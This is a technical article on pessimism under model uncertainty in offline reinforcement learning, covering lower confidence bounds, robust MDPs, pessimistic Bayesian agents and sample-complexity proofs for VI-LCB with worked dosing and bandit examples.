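# Pessimism under model uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning and Bayesian agents

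## Why acting on an uncertain model goes wrong, and what pessimism changes

Pessimism under model uncertainty is a rule for choosing actions when an agent has learned about its environment from limited experience and may be wrong about it. The agent estimates the value of each action near the low end of the range consistent with the evidence, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The rule is used mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards what to do. Researchers apply it to programs that must learn from a fixed set of records, such as hospital files, and to agents that act while they learn and could do lasting damage by experimenting. A smaller theoretical literature applies it to idealized Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to every hypothesis about the world and plan for the worst of the likely ones. In all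 these settings, the drawback is that a pessimistic agent passes up good actions it knows little about.

### The setting and its terms

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. For a doctor who adjusts a patient's dose every week, the state could be the patient's present condition, the action the dose, and the reward next week's health. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed, such as "halve the dose when blood pressure drops below 100". Its value is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a healthy week ten weeks from now counts for about a third of a healthy week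 today. The action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

The agent seldom knows the transition probabilities. Instead, it has a world model, a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action. Part of a world model might be "this drug lowers blood pressure in 60 percent of such patients." Even a perfect model can't predict the next patient's reaction with certainty, because the world is partly random. Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. For example, after a trial on one patient, nobody can tell whether the drug works in 60 percent of patients or in 20 percent.

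An online reinforcement learning agent acts, sees the result and adjusts, as in a drug trial where each outcome informs the next prescription. An offline agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction before deployment, as when an analyst derives a dosing rule from old hospital records. The policy that collected the dataset, here the habits of the doctors who wrote those records, is called the behavior policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the difference between the two settings as one of coverage, since an online learner can explore to fill gaps in its data, while an offline learner has only what the behavior policy collected and must guard against the gaps.

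The two settings also need different measures of failure. For a policy learned offline, the natural measure is suboptimality, also called simple regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy returned. If the best dosing rule gives a patient 80 healthy weeks and the learned rule gives 75, the suboptimality is 5. Cumulative regret is the total value lost relative to a reference policy over the whole time an agent acts. If each of the first hundred patients in a trial loses two healthy weeks, the cumulative regret is 200, even if the trial's final rule is perfect.

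### How maximizing inflates value

An agent with an estimate of each action's value will normally take the action with the highest estimate. It then tends to overestimate the value of the action it chose, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose ten treatments are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount. The treatment with the highest estimate will nearly always be one that was overestimated, so the agent expects more than it gets. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where anyone who ranks projects by estimated value should expect the top one to disappoint.

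*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) illustrates the size of the effect with a simple case. Suppose m actions have the same true value and each estimate has an independent error, uniform between −1 and 1. The m errors divide that interval into m + 1 gaps, each with an average length of 2/(m + 1), so the highest error is on average 2/(m + 1) below 1. The highest estimate therefore exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 1/3 for two actions and about 0.82 for ten. The bias does not depend on the errors being independent. If the errors across the actions sum to zero and their mean square is C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

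In problems with many steps, overestimation spreads. Q-learning moves each action value toward a target, which is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. If that highest value is too high, it raises the target and then the estimates for earlier states. Errors are larger where data are thin, so they can change the ranking of actions, which a uniform increase would not. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this by fitting one curve for each of ten equally good actions to exact, noise-free values at a few states. The maximum of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves, which could pass through every sample, made the overestimates worse because they strayed further from the true values between samples.

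They then looked at DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari games. Its value estimates were consistently higher than the rewards its final policies earned, and in two games with extreme overestimation, scores fell when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to select the action and another to evaluate it, which brought the estimates much closer to the true values and raised scores. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still describes Double DQN as a partial remedy.

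DQN collected its own data throughout, so online learning does not fully solve the problem. But an online agent that overrates an action takes it, sees the poor result and lowers its estimate. An offline learner also picks the overrated action, but only after learning has ended, so it cannot correct the estimate. Even online, this correction requires the agent to survive the attempt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the example of a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash. This is a trap, a situation in which the agent can never regain the value it lost by entering.

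### A worked example with two arms

The smallest case that shows the problem is a bandit, an MDP with one state and no later steps, whose actions are called "arms", as on a slot machine. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses one to explain why the obvious offline method, choosing the arm with the highest average reward in the dataset, fails. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0, so its true mean is 1/4. Suppose the dataset contains 999 draws of arm 1 and a single draw of arm 2, which happened to give 1. The averages are then 1/2 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2, so the agent chooses arm 2 and gets 1/4 less reward per action, on average, than it would from arm 1.

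An online agent would lose little from the same mistake. If it keeps pulling arm 2 until that arm's average drops below 1/2, it needs four more pulls on average and gives up a total of one unit of reward before it returns to arm 1 for good.

A lower confidence bound (LCB) repairs the offline choice. It is an estimate minus a penalty that shrinks with data, with the penalty large enough that the true value lies above the result with high probability. Rashidinejad and colleagues take theirs from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded draws can stray from its mean:

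b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here |A| is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of draws of arm a, and δ is the accepted probability that some arm's true mean lies further than b(a) from its average. With two arms and δ = 0.001, the logarithm is about 8.29. Arm 1 gets a penalty of 0.064 and a bound of 0.436, while arm 2 gets a penalty of 2.04 and a bound of −1.04, so the LCB rule correctly picks arm 1.

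If arm 2's true mean were instead 0.9, its single draw would return 1 with probability 0.9, so the dataset would most likely look the same. LCB would again pick arm 1, this time losing 0.4 relative to arm 2. The result of the single draw doesn't affect this choice, because the penalty of 2.04 makes arm 2's bound negative for any reward between 0 and 1. With arm 1's data unchanged, arm 2 would need 20 draws averaging 0.9 for its bound to exceed arm 1's bound of 0.436.

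Averaged over all the datasets that one draw of arm 2 could produce, pessimism compares less favorably than the first half of the example suggests. When arm 2 is bad, following the highest average has an expected loss of 1/16 (it loses 1/4 a quarter of the time), while LCB loses nothing. When arm 2 is good, the expected loss is 0.04 for following the highest average and 0.4 for LCB. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would do better without LCB.

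The case for pessimism rests instead partly on the number of poorly known actions. If ten arms with mean 1/4 have one draw each, the chance that at least one of them returned 1 is about 94 percent, and the highest average is then almost always a fluke. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that more data does not by itself remove the danger. For any dataset size from 500 upward and any loss below 0.3, there is a bandit where the best arm supplies at least ten elevenths of the expected draws and the highest-average rule still loses that much in expectation. LCB's loss in such cases shrinks as the data grow. The case also rests on an assumption about who collected the data. LCB does nearly as well as any action that the dataset covers well, and this guarantee is strong if competent people chose the actions but weak if they hardly ever tried the best one.

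### Three forms of pessimism

The first form of pessimism, which carries over from bandits to full MDPs, subtracts a penalty proportional to epistemic uncertainty from the reward or value estimate of each state and action. A long plan through states with little data is therefore penalized at every step.

The second form works with whole models. The agent keeps an uncertainty set, which contains the world models that remain plausible given the data, and looks for the policy whose minimum value across those models is highest. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) gives the statistical version. It uses a history of observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then optimizes the worst case over that region.

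These two forms are often the same calculation. In the bandit, the lowest mean within b(a) of the average is the average minus b(a). In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) proves a similar result for transition probabilities. The set of plausible models contains every distribution p over next states for which the sum of (p − q)²/q is at most t, where q is the estimated distribution. If v is the reward plus whatever follows it, the worst expected value of v over this set is the mean of v under q minus √(t × the variance of v under q), with a correction when the formula would require a negative probability. Iyengar sets t in inverse proportion to the number of times the data contain the state and action, so the penalty shrinks with the square root of that count, as Hoeffding's does.

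The resemblance fails when there is very little data. After one draw of arm 2, which gave a reward of 1, the estimated variance is zero and so is the penalty. A set of this shape allows only outcomes that have been observed, so an agent using it would choose arm 2. The set's confidence level relies on a large-sample approximation, which does not hold for a single draw. Iyengar also describes sets that limit the plain sum of the differences |p − q|. After one draw, such a set at a 99.9 percent confidence level would include every possible mean for arm 2, so how cautious worst-case planning is depends on the set it uses.

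The third form is Bayesian. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks its world models by posterior weight, the probability it assigns each one after seeing the data. It takes the top models until their combined weight exceeds β, the pessimism level, and follows the policy with the best worst-case value across them. (The full agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, a human or trusted policy.) Suppose the agent is sure about arm 1 and thinks arm 2's mean is either 0.25 or 0.9, with equal odds at the start. One payout of 1 from arm 2 moves the weights to 22 and 78 percent. At β = 0.75, the agent considers only the 0.9 model and picks arm 2. At β = 0.95, it considers both models, so arm 2's worst-case mean is 0.25 and the agent picks arm 1. A small change in β can therefore reverse a decision if it adds another model to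 the set.

On the same dataset the rules compare as follows, with 0.25 and 0.9 as the candidate means wherever a rule needs a posterior.

| Rule | Score of arm 1 | Score of arm 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.50 | 1.00 | arm 2 |
| Average over the posterior | 0.50 | 0.76 | arm 2 |
| Optimism: top of the confidence interval, at most 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | arm 2 |
| Pessimism: average minus penalty | 0.44 | −1.04 | arm 1 |
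| Pessimism: worst mean within the penalty, at least 0 | 0.44 | 0.00 | arm 1 |
| Pessimism: worst of the top 75% of the posterior | 0.50 | 0.90 | arm 2 |
| Pessimism: worst of the top 95% of the posterior | 0.50 | 0.25 | arm 1 |

The ordinary Bayesian answer is to average over the posterior. Smith and Winkler recommend this "disciplined skepticism" against the optimizer's curse, because a prior under which few arms are outstanding pulls a lucky estimate back down. If the agent had begun with odds of nine to one that arm 2 was the bad kind, arm 2's posterior average would be 0.44, and the agent would choose arm 1 without considering a worst case. If the prior is right, the chosen action performs on average as well as the agent expects. But an agent that averages will still accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough gain, and it relies on the prior where data are scarce. Pessimism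 gives up some average performance for protection against the plausible models under which an action turns out badly.

An optimistic agent adds the uncertainty penalty instead of subtracting it, so little-known actions look attractive and it tries them. This is often the better rule online, because trying an action corrects an estimate that was too high. An agent that underrates an action gets no such correction, because it never takes the action again. Cohen and Hutter modeled their agent on an optimistic one by Sunehag and Hutter (2015), which takes the best case over a finite set of models, whereas theirs takes the worst. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing deliberate optimism with the overestimation that maximizing produces. Deliberate optimism adds a bonus to actions whose values the agent treats as uncertain, while the overestimation appears in values it treats as certain.

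### Worst-case Q-learning and robust MDPs

Reinforcement learning researchers first used worst-case planning to guard against bad luck, and only later to guard against bad models. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a variant of Q-learning that seeks the policy with the best worst-case return. Each update keeps the lower of the old value and the new target, so values can only fall. In Heger's example, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but can earn as little as 44 + 2γ, and another earns 310 + 2γ every time. The worst-case rule chooses the second policy, although its expected value is one unit lower. Few people would object to that choice, but the rule would make it even if the bad outcome came once in a million tries. Gaskett (2003) tested Heger's method in a small world with a cliff and some randomness and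 found, as García and Fernández report, that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett's compromise blends the values of the best and worst next actions with an adjustable weight. With equal weights, the agent was as pessimistic as Heger's, but it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's did not.

In a robust MDP, the agent averages over chance outcomes but assumes the least favorable transition probabilities in an uncertainty set. Iyengar, in a report that became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for suitable sets this takes barely more computation than ordinary planning. Iyengar's proof needs a condition called rectangularity, under which the worst case for one state and action places no limit on the worst case for any other, so the agent can solve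 the problem one state at a time. Cohen and Hutter object that this line of work assumes transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere, to a uniform accuracy. An agent learns about a state by visiting it, so to meet this assumption it must already have observed every failure the robust policy is supposed to avoid. The objection is strongest against sets with one tolerance for the whole world. If the set is wider for actions with fewer observations, an untried action has a very bad worst case and the agent avoids it. The agent then doesn't need to have seen the failure, but it also stays close to its data. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to a fixed sample, choosing the actions with the highest worst-case return over every world compatible with the recorded trajectories. They assumed a deterministic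 world in which similar states and actions have similar results, which limits how bad the unseen parts can be.

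## Proofs for fixed datasets with few states: lower confidence bounds

A pessimistic agent stays close to its data, so its performance depends on what the data cover. For MDPs with few enough states to list in a table, researchers now know almost exactly how much data an offline learner needs, and a learner that subtracts a penalty from each action value needs only about that much.

### Covering one policy instead of all of them

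To compare a policy with a dataset, one can ask how much attention each gives to every pair of a state and an action. For a policy π, the occupancy

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

is the discounted share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. These shares sum to 1. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a record in the dataset shows that pair. Most of the proofs assume that the records are independent draws, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by the single-policy concentrability coefficient,

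C* = the maximum over all (s, a) of d*(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where d* is the occupancy of the optimal policy and 0/0 counts as 0. If C* is 5, every pair that the optimal policy visits turns up in the data at least a fifth as often as it does under that policy. C* can't fall below 1, because both sets of shares sum to 1, and it equals 1 only when the data look exactly like the optimal policy's own experience.

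Older proofs, such as the one in Munos (2007), also took the maximum of this ratio over all policies. That uniform coefficient is finite only if the data cover everything any policy could reach, even a very bad one.

C* and the uniform coefficient can differ by a factor of thousands. Suppose every patient starts out stable, and γ = 0.9. The standard dose keeps a patient stable, while a double dose causes a crisis that no later dose can end. Suppose also that 99 percent of the records show stable patients on the standard dose, 0.98 percent show stable patients on the double dose, and the remaining 0.02 percent are split evenly between patients in crisis on the standard dose and patients in crisis on the double dose. The optimal policy always gives the standard dose, so it spends all its time on the pair that makes up 99 percent of the data, and C* is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A policy that gives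 one double dose and then returns to the standard dose spends 90 percent of its discounted time on patients in crisis taking the standard dose. That pair makes up 0.01 percent of the data, so the uniform coefficient is 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000.

The data requirements below are proportional to the coefficient, so a guarantee based on the uniform coefficient would require nearly 9,000 times as many records to learn the same obvious rule. The only way to lower that coefficient is to collect more records of patients in crisis, which nobody would want to do.

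### Value iteration with lower confidence bounds

Value iteration, a standard way to plan in a known MDP, starts with all values at zero and repeatedly replaces each action value with the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds) does the same with a model estimated from the data and subtracts a penalty at every update. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents it for known rewards between 0 and 1, as follows.

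1. Count the records N(s, a) for each state and action.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities P̂(s′ | s, a) as the fraction of those records in which s′ came next. Where there are no records, any distribution will do.
3. Choose a penalty b(s, a) that, with high probability, exceeds the error that P̂ causes in the expected next value. The simplest choice comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is √(L/N(s, a)) / (1 − γ), where L is a logarithmic term and 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value.
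4. Update every pair by Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − b(s, a), 0 }, where V(s′) is the highest action value in s′.
5. Repeat until the values settle, then return the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

Each round shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ, so the number of rounds is roughly 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm.

With 10,000 records from the hospital example, a reward of 1 for each dose that leaves the patient stable, and L set to 1 for simplicity, the penalties are 0.10 for the standard dose in a stable patient, 1.01 for the double dose, and 10 for either dose in a crisis. The crisis values and the value of the double dose stay at zero. The value of the standard dose converges to the solution of V = 1 + 0.9V − 0.10, which is about 9.0. This is below the true value of 10, but the greedy policy is still correct.

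The proofs use much larger constants. In the version that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze, L is 2,000 times a logarithm, and each round uses a fresh batch of records. With 10,000 records, the penalty on the standard dose would be about 170, even though no value can exceed 10. Their algorithm starts by copying the most common action in each state and changes its policy only when an estimated value rises. In this example, no estimate would rise until the dataset had about 1.2 billion records. The proofs show how the need for data grows, but anyone who runs the method would choose a smaller constant.

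### Why only the optimal path needs data

The main result about VI-LCB bounds its loss by the penalties on the pairs the optimal policy visits. Chen and colleagues' proof has three steps, leaving aside the small errors from stopping after finitely many rounds. Let Q̂ and V̂ be the final estimates and π̂ the greedy policy, and suppose every penalty is at least as large as the error it is meant to cover.

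The first step shows that the estimate never exceeds the true value of π̂. Since the penalty outweighs the model's error, Q̂(s, a) is at most r(s, a) plus γ times the true expected value of V̂ at the next state. The true action value of π̂ satisfies the same relation with equality, with its own true value in place of V̂. The margin between truth and estimate at any pair is therefore at least γ times the average margin at the next state. Let m be the smallest margin anywhere. If m were negative, this would give m ≥ γm, which is impossible for a negative number when γ is below 1. (Where the update sets Q̂ to zero, the truth can't be lower, because rewards are never negative.)

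The second step shows that V̂ is not too far below the best achievable value, V*. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so V̂(s) is at least the estimate for the optimal action, Q̂(s, π*(s)). That estimate is at most 2b(s, π*(s)) below r plus γ times the true expected next V̂, because the algorithm subtracts b and the model's error can lower the estimate by up to another b.

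The third step compares this with V*, which equals r plus γ times the expected next V* under the optimal action. Subtracting gives

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2b(s, π*(s)) + γ E[V*(s′) − V̂(s′)].

Here s′ is the state the optimal policy reaches next, so the same inequality applies there, and again at the state after that. Adding up the terms, and using the first step to replace V̂ with the value of π̂, gives

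V* − V^π̂ ≤ 2 E[ Σₜ γᵗ b(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) ],

where the expectation follows the path of the optimal policy.

In the hospital example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.10/(1 − 0.9), or about 2. The actual loss is zero, so the bound is loose, but it does not depend on the size of the penalties in the crisis state, which are 10 here.

Without the penalty, the proof would also have to control the amount by which the agent overestimates its own policy. That amount depends on errors along the path of π̂, which isn't known in advance, so older proofs needed data everywhere. Pessimism makes this term zero or negative, and the remaining term depends only on a single fixed path. With optimism, an online agent's regret is instead at most the sum of the bonuses along its own path, and those bonuses shrink because the agent keeps collecting data there.

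The same argument works with any other policy in place of the optimal one. If the best treatment is missing from the records, C* is infinite, but VI-LCB still does nearly as well as the best treatment plan that the records cover. The first step is also useful in practice because a hospital can compute V̂ from its files, and with high probability the learned policy is worth at least V̂. The hospital can't compute C*, which depends on the optimal policy.

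Writing the penalties in terms of N, the total number of records, gives a rate. A pair on the optimal path has about Nμ(s, a) records, which is at least N d*(s, a)/C*. Substituting this into the Hoeffding penalty and weighting each state by its occupancy gives a sum of √(d*(s)C*/N) over the states. The occupancies sum to 1, so their square roots sum to at most √S, where S is the number of states. The loss is therefore at most √(SC*/N) / (1 − γ)², up to constants and logarithms. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up penalties over time and the other from the size of each penalty.

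### Bandits and near-expert data

In a bandit, the optimal path is a single pull of the best arm, and C* is one divided by that arm's share of the data. The inequality then limits the loss to at most 2b(a*), from which Rashidinejad and colleagues derive a bound of order √(C*/N). With ten arms and 10,000 draws, a quarter of them on the best arm, their bound puts the loss below about 0.11 with 98 percent probability. The other nine arms affect the bound only through the logarithm of the number of arms, however badly the data cover them.

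Choosing the arm with the highest average has no such guarantee. C* is at most 1.1 in all the earlier bandits where this rule fails despite a large dataset.

When C* is at least 2, no method can improve on √(C*/N) by more than a logarithmic factor. When C* is below 2, the best arm supplies most of the data. The loss from picking the most common arm then shrinks exponentially, but LCB does not match that rate.

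The picture changes in a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a state, acts once and is finished, like a doctor who treats each patient a single time. For two or more states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss of LCB is at most of order

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

and that no method can guarantee a smaller order for any C*.

The S/N term comes from states where the optimal action never appears in the data. A common state almost certainly has at least one record of its optimal action, and a rare state adds little because it seldom comes up, so each state contributes at most order 1/N. The other term has C* − 1 in place of C* because near-expert data contain few bad actions. Optimal actions make up at least 1/C* of the data, so other actions make up at most 1 − 1/C*. In a state where the optimal action has at least ten times as many records as the rest combined, the penalties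 on the other actions are more than three times the penalty on the optimal one. With a suitable constant, this difference offsets any average that is high by chance, and LCB almost always picks the optimal action, even if its advantage is tiny. The remaining states can hold at most a share 10(C* − 1) of the patients, which is 10 percent when C* is 1.01. The usual square-root error arises only in those states.

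At C* = 1 the first term vanishes and the loss falls as S/N. This is the rate of imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions. Ignoring constants, with 100 states and 10,000 records the bound is 0.01 at C* = 1 and 0.11 at C* = 2. Ten times as much data lowers the first bound to 0.001 but the second only to about 0.033.

Copying is much less reliable than LCB once the data are slightly imperfect. For any C* between 1 and 2, there is a contextual bandit in which taking the most common action in each state loses at least C* − 1 even with unlimited data, because the wrong action is the most common one in that share of cases. LCB picks the right action in those states once there are enough records to show that the wrong action has a lower average reward. It doesn't require C* as an input, so users don't have to decide in advance whether the records came from experts.

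### The horizon gap

For full MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss of VI-LCB is at most of order √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)). When C* is within roughly 1/N of 1, the faster rate returns, as S/((1 − γ)⁴N). Their lower bound for any method is

√(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N).

To guarantee a loss of at most ε when C* is well above 1, VI-LCB therefore needed a number of records proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁵, while the lower bound showed only that any algorithm needs at least a number proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. At γ = 0.99 it is 100, and the two bounds differ by a factor of 10,000.

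A second gap concerned data that are good but not perfect. For C* between about 1 + 1/N and 1.1, the upper bound contains C* and the lower bound contains C* − 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that VI-LCB is optimal here too, and proved the better rate for a variant of it on one small MDP with three steps and two states per step. This case is difficult because a count ten times larger no longer determines which action is chosen. The comparison also includes the estimated value of the next state, which may favor the wrong action.

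The rate derived above contains two factors of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so squaring it gives four of the five powers. The fifth comes from splitting the data. Using a fresh batch in each round simplifies the proof because the estimated values are independent of the records used to update them. However, each round then gets only about a fraction (1 − γ) of the data. To reach the lower bound, a proof had to remove one power from the penalty and one from the splitting.

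The penalty was wasteful because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a next-state value that swings across the whole range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). A Bernstein penalty uses the variance instead. It is roughly

√(Var(V)/N(s, a)) + 1/((1 − γ)N(s, a)),

where Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the estimated model. At any one step that variance could be as large as 1/(1 − γ)², but it can't be that large at every step. The total discounted reward has a variance of at most 1/(1 − γ)², and this total is made up of contributions from about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The average variance along the optimal path is therefore only of order 1/(1 − γ), which saves one power.

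### How later work closed it

Much of the work uses the finite-horizon setting, where an episode lasts H steps and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. H replaces the effective horizon in the bounds. Xie and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound of H⁴SC*/ε² samples, in which the power of H is 4 instead of 3 because there are H separate transition models to learn. They also showed that VI-LCB with a Hoeffding penalty needs H⁶SC*/ε² samples.

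*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lists the intermediate results. Yin and Wang (2021) reduced the power of H to 5 with one method. With another they reduced it to 4, but with an extra term of H⁴/(d_min ε), where d_min is the smallest nonzero probability of any state-action pair in the data distribution. A single very rare pair can make this term huge, even if the optimal policy never visits that pair.

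Xie and colleagues also reached the fourth power, through variance reduction. This technique uses a large share of the data to estimate a fixed reference value and the rest to estimate only the small difference between the reference and the current estimate. Their extra term, H^6.5 SC*/ε, dominates at larger ε and becomes negligible as ε shrinks. The number of samples a method needs before it performs optimally is its burn-in cost. For this method it is H⁹SC*, or about 77 trillion samples when H = 20, S = 50 and C* = 3.

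Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether pessimism also works without a model. Their LCB-Q makes one pass through the data and changes a single entry of the value table per record. In the discounted form, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η{ r + γV(s′) − b },

where both the learning rate η and the penalty b shrink as records of the pair accumulate. V(s) rises when the highest action value in s does and never falls. LCB-Q saves memory because it stores no table of transition probabilities. It needs H⁶SC*/ε² samples, the same as VI-LCB with a Hoeffding penalty. A variance-reduced version needs H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε, with a burn-in cost of H⁶SC*, or 9.6 billion samples for the numbers above.

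Li and colleagues then proved that plain VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty needs only H⁴SC*/ε² samples for every ε up to H, with no burn-in and no variance reduction. In the discounted setting the figure is SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²). The algorithm for that setting uses all the data in every round, so the estimated values depend on the same records as the model, and the usual concentration inequalities no longer apply directly. The proof gets around this one state at a time. It replaces the state with one that the agent can never leave, and picks a reward there that keeps all the estimated values unchanged. The altered model doesn't use that state's transition records, except through the single number chosen as the reward, so the inequalities apply again. (The finite-horizon algorithm still splits the data, but only in two.)

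The comparison of bounds below omits constants and logarithms. It assumes an episode of 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, 50 states, C* = 3 and a tolerated loss of 1.

| Method | Samples needed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB, Hoeffding penalty (Xie and colleagues) | H⁶SC*/ε² | 9.6 billion |
| Variance-reduced value iteration (Xie and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5 SC*/ε | 43 billion |
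| First method of Yin and Wang | H⁵SC*/ε² | 480 million |
| LCB-Q (Shi and colleagues) | H⁶SC*/ε² | 9.6 billion |
| Variance-reduced LCB-Q (Shi and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | 504 million |
| VI-LCB, Bernstein penalty (Li and colleagues) | H⁴SC*/ε² | 24 million |
| Lower bound for any method | H⁴SC*/ε² | 24 million |

Because of burn-in, Xie and colleagues' improved method (second row) has a worse guarantee at this accuracy than the simpler method it was meant to replace, even though the improved method has the optimal rate for very small ε.

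### The current bounds and what they mean for a dataset

Chen and colleagues still give SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) as the best bound for discounted MDPs, valid for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). They also prove a lower bound of the same order for C* above 2, so the sample complexity in that range is known up to logarithmic factors. For near-expert data, their upper bound still contains C* and does not improve to the faster imitation rate as C* approaches 1. Model-free methods have weaker guarantees. LCB-Q with a Bernstein penalty needs SC*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples for small ε. Variance reduction lowers the power of 1/(1 − γ) to three, but only after a long burn-in. It is not known whether any model-free method can be optimal at every sample size and keep its memory advantage.

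The lower bound uses a family of hard MDPs. Nearly every state has two actions, and both usually keep the agent where it is, with a reward of 1. Each action has a probability of roughly 1 − γ of moving the agent, most likely to a state with a lower reward. The better action does so slightly less often, by an amount of order (1 − γ)²ε. Telling apart two probabilities near 1 − γ that differ by so little takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) observations. The learner must do this in most of the S states, but only about 1/C* of the dataset's records come from those states. Multiplying the three factors gives a lower bound of order SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) on the number of records needed.

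A learner that can request samples of any state and action needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where A is the number of actions. The offline bound has C* in place of A. A dataset from competent people, with C* near 1, can therefore be more useful than an equally large one that contains every action equally often, at least for performance from the usual starting states.

C* can be large even when the data are good. If the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state and the data are uniform over all state-action pairs, C* is about SA and the bound grows with S²A. Li and colleagues correct this with a clipped coefficient, which replaces any occupancy above 1/S with 1/S before taking the ratio. In this example the clipped coefficient is A, so the bound grows only with SA, as it does for a learner that can sample at will. Their upper and lower bounds both hold with the clipped coefficient.

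To see what the discounted bound means for a dataset, take weekly dosing decisions with γ = 0.95, so that the effective horizon is 20 weeks and the highest possible value is 20. Let there be 50 patient conditions and C* = 3, and accept a loss of 1, which is 5 percent of the maximum. With constants and logarithms dropped, the bound is

50 × 3 / (0.05³ × 1²) = 1.2 million records.

The 2021 bound, with its fifth power, would give 480 million. Halving the tolerated loss quadruples the requirement to 4.8 million, while data in which the right doses are ten times rarer would instead raise it to 12 million. A tolerated loss of 10 gives 12,000 records, which is fewer than the 25,000 entries in the table of transition probabilities when there are ten possible doses. A learner can therefore find a good policy before it has enough data to estimate the whole model accurately.

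A hospital could not rely on any of these figures as a sample size. The proof by Chen and colleagues has a factor of 140 in front of the square root, which multiplies the number of records by 19,600. That raises the 1.2 million to more than 23 billion, not counting the logarithm and another constant that the proof doesn't specify. The comparisons between methods and horizons are more trustworthy than the totals, as is the growth in proportion to the number of states, S. Because of that growth, the bounds are useless for problems with too many states to enumerate, where proofs use linear or more general function classes instead.

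## Proofs for fixed datasets with many states: penalties and worst-case model sets

When a patient's state includes blood pressure, age and a dozen lab results, hardly any state occurs twice in the records. Almost every count N(s, a) is 0 or 1, so a count-based penalty is near its maximum everywhere. C*, which measures how well the data cover the optimal policy, can also be very large, because it compares frequencies separately for each exact state.

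To learn anything, the agent has to use records of some patients to predict results for others. It does this by assuming that the values or the transition probabilities belong to a restricted class, such as linear functions of a few features. The penalty can then depend on how precisely the data determine a prediction within that class, even for a state that never appears in them.

### Three sources of loss

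Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss of an offline learner into three parts. They consider episodes of H steps and a learner that estimates action values Q̂ backward from the last step. Its one-step error ι(s, a) is the true expected reward plus the expected estimate for the next state, minus Q̂(s, a). It is negative where the learner overestimates. The suboptimality of the learned policy π̂ equals

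−Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π*[ι] + Σ E_π*[Q̂(s, π*(s)) − Q̂(s, π̂(s))],

where the sums run over the H steps and each expectation follows the path of the policy in its subscript. In order, the terms are the spurious correlation, the intrinsic uncertainty and the optimization error.

The optimization error is never positive if π̂ takes the action with the highest estimate. The intrinsic uncertainty involves only errors along the path of the optimal policy. The spurious correlation is the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policy, and it is called spurious because the errors and the policy come from the same data.

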